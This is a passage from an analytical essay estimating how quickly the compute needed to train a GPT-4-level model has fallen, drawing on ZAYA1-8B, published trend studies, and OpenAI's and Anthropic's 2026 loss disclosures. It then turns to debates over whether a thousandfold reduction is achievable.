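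According to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), ZAYA1-8B's base model performs about as well as a very strong dense model with 4 billion parameters. Training such a dense model on 13.9 trillion tokens would take 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. As a rough estimate from the refitted Chinchilla formula, a larger model trained on less text could reach the same loss with 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth as much.

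If a sparse model like ZAYA1-8B could save as much, its training compute would fall to between 1.3 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, just below a thousandth of GPT-4's. This is a long extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. A shorter training run would also leave less room for the reasoning traces that ZAYA1-8B seems to depend on, and a larger model would use more compute for every answer.

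ZAYA1-8B beats GPT-4 by 35 points on GPQA Diamond, so it could lose some ability and still match GPT-4 there. Older models trained with close to the target compute scored far below GPT-4. OLMoE, an open model from 2024, took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP and scored 26.6% on GPQA, barely better than guessing, but its developers had not trained it to reason at length. A run of 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP with reasoning data from 2026 would cost about $30,000 and would show whether a model can match GPT-4 on that one test with a thousandth of the compute.

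## Trend estimates across many models

A single model trained with little compute shows how far the compute requirement had fallen by one date. To estimate how fast it falls, researchers compare dozens or hundreds of models from different years. Their central estimates are that the training compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 60 each year. The fastest rate implies that a thousandfold reduction from GPT-4 should have happened in 2024, while the slowest implies that it is still years away.

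Many of these estimates concern catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, such as GPT-4's. Frontier progress is how much better the best models get for the same compute. Catch-up progress can be faster because later developers can train on the outputs of earlier models and already know the goal is reachable.

### Two ways to measure the trend

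In the simpler method, the researcher picks a capability level, such as a score of 20 on a combined index, and lists the models that reached it. The researcher then plots training compute against release date for each model that used less compute than any earlier model on the list, and draws a line through the points. If one model needed 10^25 FLOP and another needed 10^23 two years later, the line falls tenfold a year.

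The other method uses every model in the dataset, including those that set no record, and adds a term for time to a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and arrived at this:

L = A/N^α × e^(−at) + B/D^β × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, while a and b set how quickly better methods shrink the two penalties. The constant E is missing because the data were too noisy to estimate it. A model has the same loss as one from a year earlier that has e^(a/α) times as many parameters and was trained on e^(b/β) times as many tokens. Compute is 6 × N × D, so the equivalent increase in compute is the product of these two factors. For example, if better methods were worth doubling parameters every 12 months and tokens every 28 months, they would be worth doubling compute every 8.4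 months.

### Loss from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues gathered results for over 400 language models, of which 231 had enough information for the fit. They compared the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of mostly newspaper text. After trying about 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, or fallen by a factor of 2.7 each year.

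The 2024 preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. In the NeurIPS abstract, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. According to Epoch AI, updated data widened the interval but left the central estimate unchanged. The wider interval covers nearly every estimate published since, so the study is weak evidence against any of them.

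Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain, which comes from extrapolating this trend over about a decade. No gain in the dataset reaches even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues warned that their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models with all the modern improvements can match much larger ones, which is close to the thousandfold question. Their fit also leaves out post-training, and it can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better.

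### Benchmark scores since 2023

Few developers now report losses that outsiders can compare, so newer estimates rely on benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to turn 1,324 scores from 179 models into one capability number, C, for each model. They then assumed:

C = k × ln F + b

The estimate treats capability as k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

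The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low k means extra compute added little capability within the family, so the formula attributes more of the overall improvement to better methods. Each family has four models, so twelve models from one company determine the conversion from capability to compute. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

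In December 2025 Aaron Scher drew trend lines through the models that reached each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16× a year on the median line, and almost 60× a year in an average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted more. Scher's overall guess, which Epoch AI lists in a survey of such estimates, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

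GPT-4 scores 21.5 on that index, and the lines near its level fall much more slowly than the average suggests:

| Index score | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11× | 6 |
| 20 | 8.6× | 8 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 |
| 40 | 16× | 6 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 |
| 50 | 2.1× | 2 |

The line for a score of 20 best matches GPT-4 and has the most models. It falls 8.6× a year, or about 150-fold from March 2023 to July 2025, when it ends. The yearly rate is not far above the 6× in *A Rosetta Stone*. The 60× average is due in large part to the lines for scores of 25 and 45, which describe catching up with later models.

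Anson Ho, the first author of both statistical studies, later gave a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, in Epoch AI's newsletter. His 80% interval was 2× to 50×, and he said the guess might change from day to day. The same article includes a simpler check based on two models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which came out five years later and scored higher on MMLU. Judging by how much extra compute earlier GPT models needed for a similar gain, methods improved by 2× to 5× a year over those five years.

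### How the estimates can go wrong

**Differences between laboratories.** The formula with a time term assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute, and the estimate of progress is too low. If later models in the data come more often from the best laboratories, the estimate is too high. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, or about 1.1× a year instead of 2.7×. Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

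**Some trend lines rest on too few models**, and a line through a handful of points can have almost any slope. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the first model on the line for a score of 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with an estimated compute far below Grok 3's. Methods did not improve by an order of magnitude in a week, and xAI had probably just used a lot of compute. Without Grok 3, the line still falls about 3,000× a year. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, compute would fall 5^12-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

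Drawing the trend line through the models that used the least compute also biases it towards underestimates. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model is more likely to set a record and pull the line down, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Scher's early results reached about 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. Using ZAYA1-8B's reported parameter count without adding its output table would have caused the same kind of error, because it implies a 330-fold reduction.

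**Distilled models.** Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because the compute reported for such a model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, the model it learned from. However, developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher. Scher kept distilled models, reasoning that future developers will also have existing models to learn from. This choice strongly affects Scher's sanity check, which compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months later, performed better and took about 12 times less compute, which implies that the compute needed fell roughly 50× a year. But it probably learned from a larger Qwen3 model. Adding the pretraining compute of the smaller possible teacher brings its total to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 7.8 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B, which removes nearly all of the gain.

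**Benchmark tuning.** Newer models have been trained more on exam-style questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models they tested equal amounts of this training, most of the apparent progress disappeared. The Artificial Analysis index is also biased against GPT-4 because it includes tests of using software tools, which hardly any developers trained models to do in 2023. A later model can therefore score higher than GPT-4 on the index without being better at the tasks GPT-4 was built for.

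A fit that attributes progress only to the date also counts scale-dependent gains, which come from using more training compute, as new invention. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled about every six months. At that pace, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, which grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, would have grown 1.7-fold every year.

Gundlach and colleagues find that, at a fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35× a year, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over a decade. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale in both of their statistical studies, but had too little data to measure it in either.

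### Falling prices

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most estimates of the fall in training compute requirements. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13× a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall since 2023 at 47% a quarter.

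In Epoch AI's older dataset, *LLM inference price trends*, the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all the scores, the yearly decline ranged from a factor of 9 to 900.

These figures leave out training compute. The price of an answer depends on the number of tokens the model writes, the compute per token, the cost of the chips and the seller's markup. Developers can even lower the price by using extra compute to train a small model far past the compute-optimal point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Part of the fall in prices may therefore come from training runs that are larger than necessary to reach the same capability.

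Competition can also lower prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* separates this effect from technical progress by looking only at open models. Anyone can run an open model on their own chips and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Tadepalli reports that researchers find an improvement of roughly 3× a year for open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which is about 1.3× a year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that some of the price cuts may be subsidies, because investors cover AI companies' losses.

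Tadepalli needed a single rate for a model of whether AI research could speed itself up, and pooled four estimates:

| Source | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1× | 1/6 |
| Image recognition | 2.5× | 1/6 |

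The weighted geometric mean is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli put half the weight on prices to estimate how fast models become cheaper to run. Only a third of the weight is on estimates for training language models, all based on data that end in 2023, so the average adds little to what was already known about training compute.

### Testing the rates on GPT-4

The table shows how much compute it would take to train a GPT-4-level model in December 2026 if each yearly rate had held steady for the 3.75 years since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The costs assume $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, as before.

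| Yearly rate | Reduction by December 2026 | FLOP needed | Cost | Date of a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 6 | 3.6 × 10^24 | $5 million | Late 2037 |
| 3× | 60 | 3.4 × 10^23 | $480,000 | Mid-2029 |
| 6× | 830 | 2.5 × 10^22 | $36,000 | Early 2027 |
| 10× | 5,600 | 3.8 × 10^21 | $5,000 | March 2026 |
| 16× | 33,000 | 6.4 × 10^20 | $900 | September 2025 |
| 60× | 4.7 million | 4.5 × 10^18 | $6 | Late 2024 |

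The lowest rate is roughly what Whitfill and Gundlach each found for the years since GPT-2. The highest, 60× a year, can't be right for GPT-4, because a GPT-4-level model would now take less compute than the 45-minute run with which Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2. At 16× a year, it would take about 15 times as much compute as a nanochat run that matches the largest GPT-2, and nobody has come anywhere near GPT-4 across a broad range of tests with that little compute.

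The largest reduction anyone has shown is the 140- to 190-fold one for ZAYA1-8B on GPQA Diamond. Measured from GPT-4's release to the release of each cheaper match, the yearly rates are:

| Measure | Cheapest match | Reduction | Rate up to its release | Rate if still the cheapest in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | ZAYA1-8B | 140 to 190 | About 5× | About 4× |
| HumanEval | Instella-MoE | 175 | 4.4× | 4.0× |
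| MMLU | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 78 | 5.7× | 3.2× |
| MMLU, without a stronger teacher | DeepSeek-V3's base model | 6 | 2.8× | 1.6× |

The matches rule out rates of 1.6× and 3× for exam scores when the developer may use teacher models and long reasoning, but the lack of matches with even less compute is only weak evidence against faster rates. A rate of 6× predicts a reduction four to six times larger than the best one shown on GPQA Diamond, but training small models on far more text than necessary could explain that gap.

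A rate of 10× a year remains possible on this one benchmark, but only if a compute-optimal version of ZAYA1-8B could save another factor of 8, which nobody has tested. With that saving, the reduction in May 2026 would have been a factor of between 1,100 and 1,500, and 10× a year predicts about 1,500. Even then, 16× a year would predict a reduction more than 4 times too large.

The fall also seems to be slowing. By December 2024, Phi-4 had beaten GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond with 26 times less compute, a drop of about 6× a year. From Phi-4 to ZAYA1-8B, compute fell only 3× to 4× a year. Two models are too few to establish a slowdown, but Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a new level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 75× a year at first to 4.7× a year two years later. GPT-4's level is no longer new, so an average over newer capabilities probably overstates how fast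 the compute needed to reach it will fall.

Much of the 4× to 6× a year on exams comes from long reasoning. If long reasoning accounts for a factor of 10, as Ho and Berg estimate, the rest of ZAYA1-8B's improvement amounts to between 2.3× and 2.5× a year. For a developer without a stronger model to use as a teacher, public results support only 1.6× to 2.8× a year, although few laboratories have tried to match GPT-4 that way. For loss on ordinary text, there is no model known to match GPT-4 with less compute, and the main evidence is still the 2.7× a year estimated from models of 2012 to 2023. If that rate had continued, the reduction since GPT-4 would now be about 40-fold and would reach a thousandfold in 2030.

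## What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

The companies that train the best models know the loss each model reached and how much compute its training took. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these losses but not the compute used to reach them.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026, which proposes loss as a common measure, covers 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

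| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing "groundbreaking results in mathematics" | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These losses can't be compared with the 1.90 that the Chinchilla formula gives for a model of GPT-4's size. They are far lower because code is more predictable than web text.

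A loss of 0.91 on this code is the most stable definition of GPT-4-level offered so far. Epoch AI has already revised GPT-4's index score, but a model's loss on fixed text doesn't change. Post-training and long reasoning can't help a model reach it either, since OpenAI measures the base model. But only OpenAI has the test code, so nobody else can check whether their model qualifies. If OpenAI also published the losses of a few public base models on the same code, outsiders could use the one closest to 0.91 as a stand-in for GPT-4 on any text.

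### The steep fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fits two straight lines to the 13 losses. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

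The ratio is so large partly because the earlier period was nearly flat. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years between them came from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

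More compute could explain much of the fall. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra finished pretraining five or six months after that, which was enough time for a larger run. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. However, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

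The second candidate is better methods, some of which gw's account also includes. The third is that the training text has come to resemble the test. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that losses on the three correlated strongly. This is some evidence against Ord's objection, but the oldest of those models is from January 2025, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the training text has changed since GPT-4.

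The tokeniser may also explain some of the pattern. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 has the same total error spread over fewer tokens. Its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. That increase would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

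More data could separate these explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. The 2026 models should lie on the older models' curve if compute explains the fall, and below it if better methods do. Losses on novels, news and other languages would test Ord's objection, because a model trained on more code should improve mainly on code. Reporting the loss per character would remove the effect of the tokeniser. The cleanest evidence would come from small models trained with the same compute but each with a different year's recipe.

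### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but said that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

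Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. The companies used different test texts, so we can't tell from the curves which company has the lower loss.

Kaplan's remarks about compute are more relevant to a thousandfold reduction. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, and these models can do far more. The figure is in operations rather than dollars, so cheaper or better-used chips can't explain it. But "algorithmic progress" here presumably includes better data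 and reinforcement learning as well as better ways of learning from text, and a model's training total normally leaves out the compute used to generate its training data with other models.

Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. Researchers who fit statistical trends to overestimates of recent models' compute will underestimate how quickly methods have improved, unless the estimates for older models are too high by the same factor.

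Someone arguing against a limit based on loss has a reason to emphasise progress that loss doesn't capture, but there is outside evidence on this point.

### Capability that loss misses

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 147 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 122 for GPT-4. It came out in April 2025, midway through the period when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, versus 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the index but almost no change in loss.

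The 19 open models are all reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for the tokeniser. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement would have happened even if loss had not changed. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

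OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that point. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. According to Techkoll, they think the balance between loss and this ability has shifted over time among OpenAI's models. METR calls this a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less than its reports.

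Because of the gap, a developer with a small budget could train a model that passes GPT-4's index score while its loss on OpenAI's code is still well above 0.91. This may already be true of the smallest models that match GPT-4 on exams, since their base models score lower than GPT-4's base model on most tests.

### From loss to a compute multiplier

When two models have the same loss, the compute multiplier is the ratio of their training compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, which is compatible with either rapid progress in efficiency or almost none, depending on how much compute GPT-5.2's base model took. If it took 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI's compute multiplier over the 2.75 years between them was about 2, or 1.3× a year. If it took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the multiplier was about 10, or 2.3× a year.

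Comparing models with different losses also requires an estimate of what GPT-4's methods would have achieved with more compute. Suppose GPT-3.5 took a tenth of GPT-4's compute and the two used equally good methods. Ten times more compute then lowers the loss by 0.08. Getting from 0.91 down to 0.76 is a fall of 0.15, and the old methods would need:

10^(0.15/0.08) ≈ 75 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

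If the new model actually took 10^26 FLOP, its compute multiplier is 16. The answer changes a great deal with either unknown:

| GPT-4's compute relative to GPT-3.5's | FLOP the old methods need for 0.76 | Multiplier if the new model took 10^26 FLOP | Multiplier if it took 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.3 × 10^26 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 1.6 × 10^27 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 30 times | 1.2 × 10^28 | 120 | 12 |

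A multiplier below 1 would mean that methods had become worse, so that combination of assumptions is probably wrong. The calculation probably underestimates the multiplier in general, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, and GPT-4 surely had better methods than GPT-3.5. Training text that was more similar to the test code would raise the estimate.

Even an exact multiplier at this scale might not apply to a run of 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, since some improvements help large runs more than small ones. The more useful figure would be the least compute with which OpenAI's 2026 recipe reaches 0.91. OpenAI could probably estimate it without a new training run. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its loss on internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A similar curve for the 2026 recipe would give the compute needed to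 reach GPT-4's level.

### Amodei's fourfold a year

The best-known estimate from inside a laboratory dates from early 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that compute multipliers were adding up to "maybe ~4x/year". He said they were often small, around 1.2×, sometimes around 2×, and occasionally around 10×. Four multipliers of 1.2× and one of 2× would together give about 4×. In a 2020 paper, Amodei's team had estimated the rate at 1.68× a year.

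At a steady 4× a year, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level would fall about 180-fold by December 2026 and a thousandfold in early 2028. The 180-fold reduction is close to what ZAYA1-8B has shown on one benchmark, but Amodei may not have been counting the same thing. His example of a 2× multiplier is a coding score that costs $5 million to reach instead of $10 million, and his definition includes running a model more efficiently on its hardware.

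In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that this probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more of them, and the extra traffic between chips cuts the figure to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, they might record a 1.5× multiplier, even though the chips are only as busy as they were before the expansion. In Byrnes's other example, a new chip does low-precision arithmetic quickly, and engineers adapt the training software to use it, which lowers the cost by a factor of 1.3. An outsider would already have counted that saving as cheaper hardware.

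Neither example reduces the number of operations. If adaptation to hardware made up a factor of 1.5 in Amodei's 4×, the remaining saving in training compute would be 2.7× a year, which happens to equal the estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023. Byrnes has no inside knowledge of how Anthropic counts, and admits to never having trained language models. Byrnes doubts the 4× figure mainly because it would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, while changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 seem to account for less than 10-fold. Some commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, with slower progress before.

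Kaplan's statement is about the number of operations, so it makes hardware a less likely explanation for the progress of 2026. Byrnes's narrower claim about learning algorithms could still be true, because most of the gain could have come from data and reinforcement learning.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders have closely examined the missing figures only once. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal figures, including some on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

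METR was able to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic's models are probably improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The published figures measure improvement over time and don't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

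METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full data may not yield a clear multiplier for R&D acceleration.

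Anthropic's stated reason suggests it has methods or results its competitors lack and could use. Someone starting from a public training script would lack them too, so even a large efficiency gain inside Anthropic might not reduce the compute that person needs until the methods leaked or others rediscovered them.

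## Arguments over reaching a thousandfold from a small codebase

The leading laboratories keep their best methods private, so people who argue over a thousandfold drop have to add up the reductions from published methods. Their totals for the same body of research differ by a factor of 50 or more.

### Nesov's argument from Llama 3

One such argument began in late 2024 in the comments on *A path to human autonomy*, an essay about keeping humans in control of advanced AI. The essay mentions in passing seven years of improvements to the Transformer "in the realm of 1000x", and its author defended the figure when challenged.

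Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, estimated the improvement at 5 to 20 times. Nesov counted only reductions in the compute needed to reach a given loss, and left out faster chips, larger runs and the Chinchilla correction. The lower figure comes from a published comparison of the original Transformer with a modernised one. The upper figure allows for methods that nobody has publicly tested in large runs. The essay's author responded with a list of improvements that included data selection, new optimisers, FlashAttention and better ways of dividing work between chips. Nesov replied that half of these don't affect the compute multiplier. FlashAttention, for example, makes the same operations run faster.

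Nesov's main evidence was Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's detailed report describes a conventional dense model with roughly the modernised design, so it already had about a 5-fold efficiency gain out of the supposed 1,000-fold. The remaining 200-fold gain should have let someone match it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or six weeks on 128 H100s for about $300,000. Many competent teams had that much money and good reason to try, but no such model existed. The essay's author conceded that the published improvements might not combine to give a 1,000-fold gain.

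A model of that kind now exists, at least judged by exam scores. Training ZAYA1-8B took 270 to 360 times less compute than training Llama 3 405B. ZAYA1-8B scores 71% on GPQA Diamond, while Meta reported about 51% on GPQA for Llama, and the two models score nearly the same on MMLU-Pro. But Nesov was talking about loss, and had set aside better ways of answering questions, such as the long reasoning that OpenAI had just introduced with o1. ZAYA1-8B depends on long reasoning and on stronger teacher models. It would score 39% on obscure facts according to Li's trend, compared with 66% for a model of Llama's size.

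DeepSeek-V3 is harder for Nesov to explain, because its base model matches Llama's on MMLU without long reasoning and with a twelfth of the compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar ratio in chip time, with 2.8 million GPU-hours against 30.8 million. If Llama had already gained a factor of 5 out of at most 20, only a factor of 4 should have been left. Better text probably explains part of the gap between 4 and 12, since Nesov's multiplier assumes the same text for both models.

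Nesov also inferred that the leading laboratories had no powerful secret methods, because Llama came close to their models with similar compute. That inference was reasonable in 2024. It is harder to maintain now that Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, under 2.5 times Llama's total, though reinforcement learning and better data may account for much of their lead over Llama. The lack of a low-compute match is therefore no longer evidence against savings by a factor in the hundreds on exam scores, but Nesov's argument still holds for loss and obscure facts.

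### A nearby ceiling or many small discoveries

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, describes an older disagreement behind such exchanges. Some people think that machine learning developers quickly get close to the most efficient way to do a task with the data and hardware they have. Byrnes associates this view with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, software tools and data, could nearly reach the state of the art in three years. Others think that there are a great many improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude.

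Byrnes leans towards the view that the ceiling is near. Leaving aside the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes together, and 2 for everything that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 9 times since 2018.

A commenter objected that the field has produced over 40 innovations and that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of them. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use many of the others, including new ways to balance work between experts and to predict several tokens at once. The commenter credited Muon alone with a factor of about 2, well above what Wen and colleagues measured. A factor of 2 for the more than 30 untested changes is a guess, because nobody has measured their combined effect.

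The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reaches a given HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the compute of two public model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. None of the three used distillation. Byrnes suspects the difference comes from the training text, since Gopher's included 2.1 terabytes of books and the public dataset used for the other two had about 0.1 terabytes. Whatever the cause, someone who starts from a short script may have to close a similar gap before making any progress on GPT-4.

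The best evidence that many small discoveries can add up to a large gain is the NanoGPT speedrun, where dozens of modest changes produced a 35-fold gain. Much of that came from updating an old script, which fits the view that a competent team soon finds most of the available gains. The later gain from n-gram hints fits that view less well because it came after two years of intense competition, though it may not carry over to large models.

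Supporters also cite fast catch-up rates, such as the median of 16× a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. But those rates include distillation and better data, and a ceiling "given the available data" rises when the data improve. Developers could be near the limit of what they can get from a fixed text and still cut the compute needed for a given exam score a hundredfold by changing the text, which is roughly what the evidence suggests so far.

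### Why the multipliers can't simply be multiplied

Improvements overlap, so their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from each change between the LSTM and the modern Transformer and got 21.7×, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9×. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the separate gains from recipe and text multiplied to 44×, but the combined gain was about 15×. In both cases, the combined gain is close to the product raised to the power 0.7. If that held more widely, a combined gain of 1,000× would require improvements whose separate gains multiply to about 19,000×.

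Some gains also fade in larger runs. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Selection makes this worse, because a researcher who tries a hundred changes in short runs and keeps the ten best will keep some that did well only by chance.

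Another problem is that GPT-4 already included some of these savings. Mixture-of-experts gives a 7.8× gain over a dense script, but only about 2× over GPT-4's reported design. Patel and Han add that many advances in model design mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Those advances save little compute in a small run.

### Adding up the savings for GPT-3

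In one such calculation, posted on a forum in early 2024, a writer who was not a machine-learning practitioner estimated how much compute OpenAI would then have needed to train a model as good as GPT-3.

| Step | Estimated saving | Did GPT-4 already have it? |
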